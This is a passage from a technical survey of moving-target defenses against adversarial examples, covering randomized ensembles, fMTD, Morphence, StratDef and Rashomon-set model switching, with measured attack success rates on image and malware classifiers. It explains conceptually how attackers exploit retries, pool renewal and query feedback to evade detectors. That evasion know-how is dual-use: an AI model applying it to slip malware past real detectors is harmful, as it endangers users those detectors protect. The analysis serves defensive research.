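1. The defender fixes the members and their sampling probabilities, and the attacker knows both.
2. The attacker takes an input and submits $n$ perturbed versions of it, all within the budget.
3. The defender draws a member afresh for each submission.
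4. The attacker wins if any answer is wrong.

Ordinary robust accuracy corresponds to $n = 1$. For larger $n$, the draws are independent, so the attacker learns nothing about the next draw from earlier answers. The attacker therefore does best by sending the single most damaging perturbation every time.

Take the earlier example of two members that each have a risk of 50%, with an even draw between them that has a risk of 45%. On 35% of inputs one perturbation fools both members, on 20% the attacker can fool only one member at a time, and on 45% neither. An attacker with $n$ tries wins on $35\% + 20\% \times (1 - 0.5^n)$ of inputs:

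| Tries per input | One fixed member | Even draw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 45% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 52.5% |
| 5 | 50% | 54.4% |
| No limit | 50% | 55% |

The attacker's second try cancels the gain from switching, and from the third try on, the pool does worse than either member alone. With unlimited tries, the attacker succeeds on every input where any member is vulnerable, so adding members can raise the attacker's eventual success rate but not lower it.

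Repeated tries can also erase the advantage of a trained pool over a single model. Attacks on the BARRE pool of four ResNet-18 networks succeeded on 47.9% of CIFAR-10 images with one try, compared with 51.3% for the pool's first member alone. The fourth member has a risk of 56.9%, so an attacker who keeps sending perturbations made for that member will pass 51.3% by the ninth try. The attacker would do even better by choosing the best target for each image.

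Random choice holds up better if failure is costly for the attacker. Suppose the system blocks the sender with probability $d$ after each failed attempt. An attacker who keeps trying until one attempt works or the system blocks them then succeeds with probability

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,d}$$

With $p = 20\%$ and $d = 50\%$, that is one in three. Some attackers also need to succeed many times in a row. If a car acts only after misreading a sign in ten consecutive frames, and a sticker fools four of five equally likely members, the chance of ten misreadings in a row is about 11%. A fixed model that misreads the sign once is likely to misread it in every similar frame.

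### A different model for each user

A defender can prevent repeated draws by randomly choosing one member for each user and keeping it. In the two-member example, an attacker with unlimited tries then succeeds on 50% of inputs, the same as against one fixed model. The attacker can try a perturbation for each member in turn, but on inputs where only one member is vulnerable, the attack fails for the half of users assigned the other member.

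As with the vendor that Abdelnabi and Fritz imagined, an attack developed on one user's copy may fail on another's. This protection lasts only until the attacker has collected all the members. If a vendor ships one of eight members at random with each product, an attacker needs about 22 copies on average to own all eight, and can then attack them jointly.

Song and colleagues avoid a fixed set of models by having each device make its own. Their design, fMTD, starts from a factory model that they assume the attacker has stolen. The device adds random noise to the model's weights and retrains it on the original data until accuracy stops improving, then repeats this to make 20 "fork" models. On CIFAR-10, retraining took 11 to 18 passes over the training data, depending on the amount of noise, compared with 44 for training from scratch. Making 20 models for road signs took about 45 minutes on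 a small computing board, which a car could do while charging. New forks can replace old ones whenever the device is idle.

All the forks vote on each image, and disagreement among them raises an alarm. This works because a perturbation made for the factory model rarely fools every fork, and the forks it does fool tend to give different wrong labels. In a preliminary test, 20 separately trained models disagreed on 51% of perturbed images. In 99.5% of the unanimous cases, the perturbation had fooled none of them. Three forks detected about 50% of perturbed images, and 20 forks detected more than 90%.

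The alarm also goes off for more than 20% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images if any disagreement counts. On German road signs, Song and colleagues could set the threshold so that the system asked the driver about one ordinary sign in 25. Assuming that the driver is always right, accuracy was above 99% without an attack, and the system withstood nearly all the perturbed images. Without a driver, the majority vote withstood up to 98% of perturbed images on road signs and on CIFAR-10.

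All these perturbations came from running the Carlini-Wagner attack on the factory model with the setting that produces the smallest changes. On CIFAR-10, their average Euclidean length was only 0.4. Song and colleagues found that larger perturbations fooled a newly trained model more often. They assume that the attacker has the training data and knows how the device makes forks, which is why they call the forks "quasi-secret". Such an attacker could make their own forks and look for perturbations that fool most of them, as Carlini and Wagner did with MagNet's autoencoders. Song and colleagues did not test this attack in the May 2019 version of their paper.

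### Replacing the pool after a set number of queries

Morphence keeps a pool of models on a server and replaces them as users send queries. In the experiments, each pool has ten models, each made by adding noise to a base model's weights and retraining it on its own set of shifted or rotated training images. Five of the ten then go through adversarial training for MNIST, and eight or nine do for CIFAR-10. A new pool replaces the old one after 1,000 queries.

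Morphence runs each query through all ten models in the current pool and returns the prediction with the highest confidence. The pool is therefore a deterministic ensemble until it expires, and retrying the same input is useless. However, the selection rule is an easy target for attackers, because they need only one model to misclassify an input with higher confidence than the other nine.

Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete (2022), in *Morphence-2.0*, measured how much this matters. On CIFAR-10, nearly all PGD perturbations went to the members without adversarial training, and Morphence did no better than an undefended network. They therefore added a detector that scores how far each input lies from the training data. Inputs above a threshold go to the adversarially trained members and the rest go to the ordinary ones, and the most confident member of the chosen group answers. The table gives accuracy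 on CIFAR-10 with nine adversarially trained members. The Morphence-2.0 column uses a threshold that about 10% of ordinary images exceed:

| Attack | One ordinary network | One adversarially trained network | Morphence | Morphence-2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 75.4% | 82.7% | 79.4% |
| FGSM on base model | 20.0% | 36.6% | 38.8% | 46.8% |
| PGD on base model | 10.1% | 14.5% | 10.3% | 52.0% |
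| Carlini-Wagner on base model | 1.3% | 1.3% | 40.9% | 44.7% |
| SPSA, using queries | 39.0% | 59.1% | 62.8% | 75.1% |
| FGSM on a substitute | 17.0% | 39.3% | 40.8% | not tested |
| Carlini-Wagner on a substitute | 51.4% | 54.7% | 55.0% | not tested |

SPSA estimates the gradient from the system's outputs on many slightly altered inputs. For the last two rows, the attacker trained a substitute model on the system's outputs.

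Morphence's 40-point lead over adversarial training in the Carlini-Wagner row probably comes from an unfair comparison. The single networks' near-zero accuracy suggests that the attack ran directly on each of them, while Morphence faced perturbations made for a base model that answers no queries. The attacks on substitute models treat every system alike, and against them Morphence leads adversarial training by 1.5 points or less. On MNIST the lead is 1.3 points for FGSM and 0.2 for Carlini-Wagner.

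These figures are also hard to compare with others because the budget let each colour value change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly ten times the usual 8/255. Changes that large should be easy to detect. With a slightly less sensitive threshold, which 5% of ordinary images exceed, only 44% of PGD perturbations went to the adversarially trained members, and accuracy under PGD fell from 52.0% to 28.2%. Amich and colleagues did not test an attacker who tries to stay below the threshold while fooling the ordinary members. Neither paper tested a white-box attack on the whole pool.

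Morphence tests the effect of pool renewal by running SPSA against the first pool and submitting the successful perturbations to the next four. On MNIST, 87% of them no longer worked, but on CIFAR-10 only 21% failed, so an attacker could reuse about four in five. This reuse is to be expected when every pool comes from the same base model by the same recipe. Before adversarial training, 95% of the FGSM perturbations that fooled one CIFAR-10 member also fooled another if both had retrained on the same images, compared with 86% if each had its own altered images.

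Renewal can also help an attacker. A perturbation that fails against one pool may succeed against the next, so an attacker who can wait has the same advantage as one who can retry against randomly drawn models.

Training time limits how often a busy server can change pools. If training a pool takes time $T_n$ and the server answers one query every $T_q$, each pool has to last for at least $T_n / T_q$ queries, or the next one won't be ready. With an hour of training and one query every 10 milliseconds, that is 360,000 queries. Morphence keeps a stock of finished pools, which allows faster changes only until the stock runs out. With an hour of training and a budget of 1,000 queries per pool, queries could arrive no faster than one every 3.6 seconds.

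### Tests on malware detectors

Rashid and Such (2023), in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, compared four of these defenses under the same attacks: Morphence, MTDeep, DeepMTD (which has the same design as fMTD) and StratDef (which switches among different types of model). The detectors label a program as malicious or harmless from a list of yes-or-no features, such as whether it calls a particular system function. The attacker changes a malicious program's features until the detector labels it harmless, but may make only changes that should keep the program working.

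The attackers did not know that the detector was a moving-target defense. Some could see only its answers, while others also had its training data. They used either transfer attacks, which rely on substitute models, or query attacks, which adjust a program according to the detector's answers. Two of the datasets contain Android programs (DREBIN and AndroZoo) and one contains Windows programs (SLEIPNIR), where the attacker could add features but not remove them. The table gives the share of attempts that got past the detector:

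| | DREBIN | SLEIPNIR | AndroZoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer attacks using only answers, average | 56% | 12.9% | 50.3% |
| Best transfer attack using only answers, highest rate | 96.3% | 42.3% | 96.1% |
| Query attacks using only answers, average | 72% | 69% | 90.3% |
| Query attacks with training data, average | 84.6% | 91% | 79.6% |

The averages for query attacks also include ordinary ensembles and a single adversarially trained network. The rates for transfer attacks count only programs that had already fooled the attacker's substitutes, so they overstate the share of all malware that would get through. Rashid and Such changed lists of features, which is easier than rebuilding working programs. Even so, most of the defenses did no better than the single adversarially trained network. Query attacks defeated most of them within 100 queries on the Android data and 150 on the Windows data.

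Two of the four defenses behaved almost like fixed models. MTDeep's game assigned every query to one model, which is the right choice when one member is clearly better than the rest but leaves the attacker no uncertainty. DeepMTD replaces its models only when it is idle, and its answers barely changed during the tests. Morphence behaved as a fixed model until its query budget ran out. Rashid and Such could estimate that budget by watching when its answers changed, which would let an attacker finish before the next renewal.

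They also submitted each successful program 100 times. Each one got through DeepMTD, Morphence and MTDeep every time, but StratDef's answers varied. In the transfer attacks, programs that had got past StratDef once did so again 95% of the time on DREBIN, 53% on SLEIPNIR and 65% on AndroZoo. A program with a 53% chance each time has a 98% chance of getting through at least once in five tries. Randomness made individual attacks less reliable, but this matters much less to an attacker who can send a program to thousands of people than to one who has a single chance against one victim.

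StratDef was still the hardest to fool with transfer attacks, which succeeded less than 1% of the time on AndroZoo. Rashid and Such attribute this partly to its mix of model types, and recommend that defenders use decision trees and other models alongside neural networks. They also recommend that defenders change models on a timer or at random, not after a set number of queries, and assume that attackers will learn the settings. For repeated queries, they suggest monitoring for sequences that look like an attack in progress, which would address the problem directly by limiting $n$ in the formula above.

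An attacker could learn more from the detector's answers than from its training data. Against the defenses that changed most, substitute models trained on about 1,500 of the detector's answers tended to work better than those trained on the defender's much larger dataset. Rashid and Such suggest that the answers contain more information about how the particular system behaves. Hiding the data therefore gives little protection if anyone can query the system freely.

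### Switching after an attack comes to light

A defender can also keep several models in reserve and change only when the current one fails. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, study this for the models that an organisation produces anyway while looking for the best one. The Rashomon set contains every model that is almost as good as the best:

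$$\hat{\mathcal{R}}(\epsilon) = \{f : \mathrm{obj}(f) \le \mathrm{obj}(\hat f) + \epsilon\}$$

Here $\hat f$ is the best model found, $\mathrm{obj}$ is its error on the training data plus a penalty for complexity, and $\epsilon$ is a small allowance, typically a loss of 1 to 3% in accuracy. If an audit finds inputs that fool the current model, the organisation can switch to another model in the set that classifies them correctly, without retraining. Hsu and colleagues call this reactive robustness.

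Two equally accurate models may fail on the same inputs. For example, two binary classifiers that are each 90% accurate on unaltered inputs may make the same errors and never disagree, or make entirely separate errors and disagree on 20% of those inputs. A replacement model helps only if it classifies the perturbed inputs correctly, and two models that often disagree on unaltered inputs may still both rely on the feature that the attacker changed.

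Switching in response to an attack also requires the defender to notice the attack, and the first attack succeeds. After the switch, the attacker can start work on the new model. An attacker who knows all the models in the set can search in advance for a perturbation that fools as many of them as possible, which is the same problem as attacking a randomized ensemble with known members.

The differences between models that make switching useful can also expose the training data. Hsu and colleagues tested groups of small decision trees on COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. More diverse groups were more accurate under attack, but they also made the data easier to reconstruct. One tree with $l$ leaves, choosing among $d$ yes-or-no features, reveals at most on the order of $l \log d$ units of information about its training data. The same counting argument gives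 a limit ten times as high for ten such trees. An organisation can reduce this risk by keeping its reserve models private, but each model it deploys gives outsiders another source of information about the data.

### What it costs to reveal a defense

A defender can keep secret whether a model has a defense, not just its weights. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) study what an attacker gains by learning only whether a model is defended. They computed perturbations on 18 models with nine attacks and tested them on 163 others, with budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The attacker needs no access to the target but has to choose whether to compute perturbations on a defended or an undefended substitute.

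Attackers did better with defended substitute models against defended targets and undefended substitutes against undefended targets, but the size of the advantage depended heavily on the target. Against undefended models, undefended substitutes lowered accuracy by 49.2 points more than the best defended ones did on CIFAR-10, and by 25.1 points more on ImageNet. Against defended models, even the least effective defended substitute lowered accuracy more than the undefended ones did, but by only 4.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.7 on ImageNet.

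An attacker who wrongly expects a defense loses most of the attack's effectiveness, while one who wrongly expects no defense loses little. Fenaux and colleagues conclude from a game between attacker and defender that merely revealing whether a model has a defense can sometimes harm its security. For a defender who already uses robust models, hiding that information has a measured benefit of a few points. An attacker could reduce this benefit further by making each perturbation work on both defended and undefended substitute models, as the attackers of Gmail's file classifier did with different architectures.

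Awad and colleagues, by contrast, found that attacks built on defended substitutes did more damage even against undefended targets, but their ImageNet budget was four times as large and they tested far fewer models. The advantage of matching may therefore depend on the budget, and a defender shouldn't count on a particular mismatch to weaken an attack.

Fenaux and colleagues set query attacks aside because a limit on the number of queries can largely stop them. The malware results suggest that this limit would have to be below 100 related queries and apply even when attackers spread their queries over many accounts. Image classifiers may allow a higher limit. Rashid and Such point out that attacks on images can need far more queries, because each query changes the input only slightly.

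### Training, memory and changing answers

Renewing the pool often requires a lot of training. Morphence used five pools of ten networks to answer 5,000 test queries, or one network for every 100 queries, and most of the CIFAR-10 networks also needed adversarial training. fMTD trains its networks on the user's device. Training 20 small road-sign networks took 45 minutes, which is manageable overnight, but larger models would take longer and need the training data on every device, where an attacker could also find it.

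A server that draws a new member for each query has to keep the whole pool in memory or wait for the chosen member to load. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, or roughly 45 megabytes at the usual precision, so 20 of them take 0.9 gigabytes. That is a lot for a small device, though not for a data centre. Morphence and fMTD also need more computation because they run several networks per query. Morphence runs all ten of its models, while fMTD with early stopping runs an average of 3.1 to 8.4 of its 20, depending on how much agreement it requires.

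Random model switching can also give different answers to the same query. If one of five equally likely members disagrees with the rest about an image, two identical queries get different answers 32% of the time. In Rashid and Such's tests, StratDef's answers to repeated inputs varied by an average of 5.7% on DREBIN and 2.7% on SLEIPNIR. The inconsistency looks like a fault to a user whose file is labeled harmless one day and malicious the next, and it makes errors harder for the operator to reproduce. An attacker can also tell from it that the system switches models.

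The defender can choose the pool member with a secret function of the input, so that identical inputs always go to the same member and honest users get consistent answers. But an attacker can get a new draw by changing one pixel by one intensity level, so this does little to limit retries unless the system also recognizes near-copies of earlier queries.
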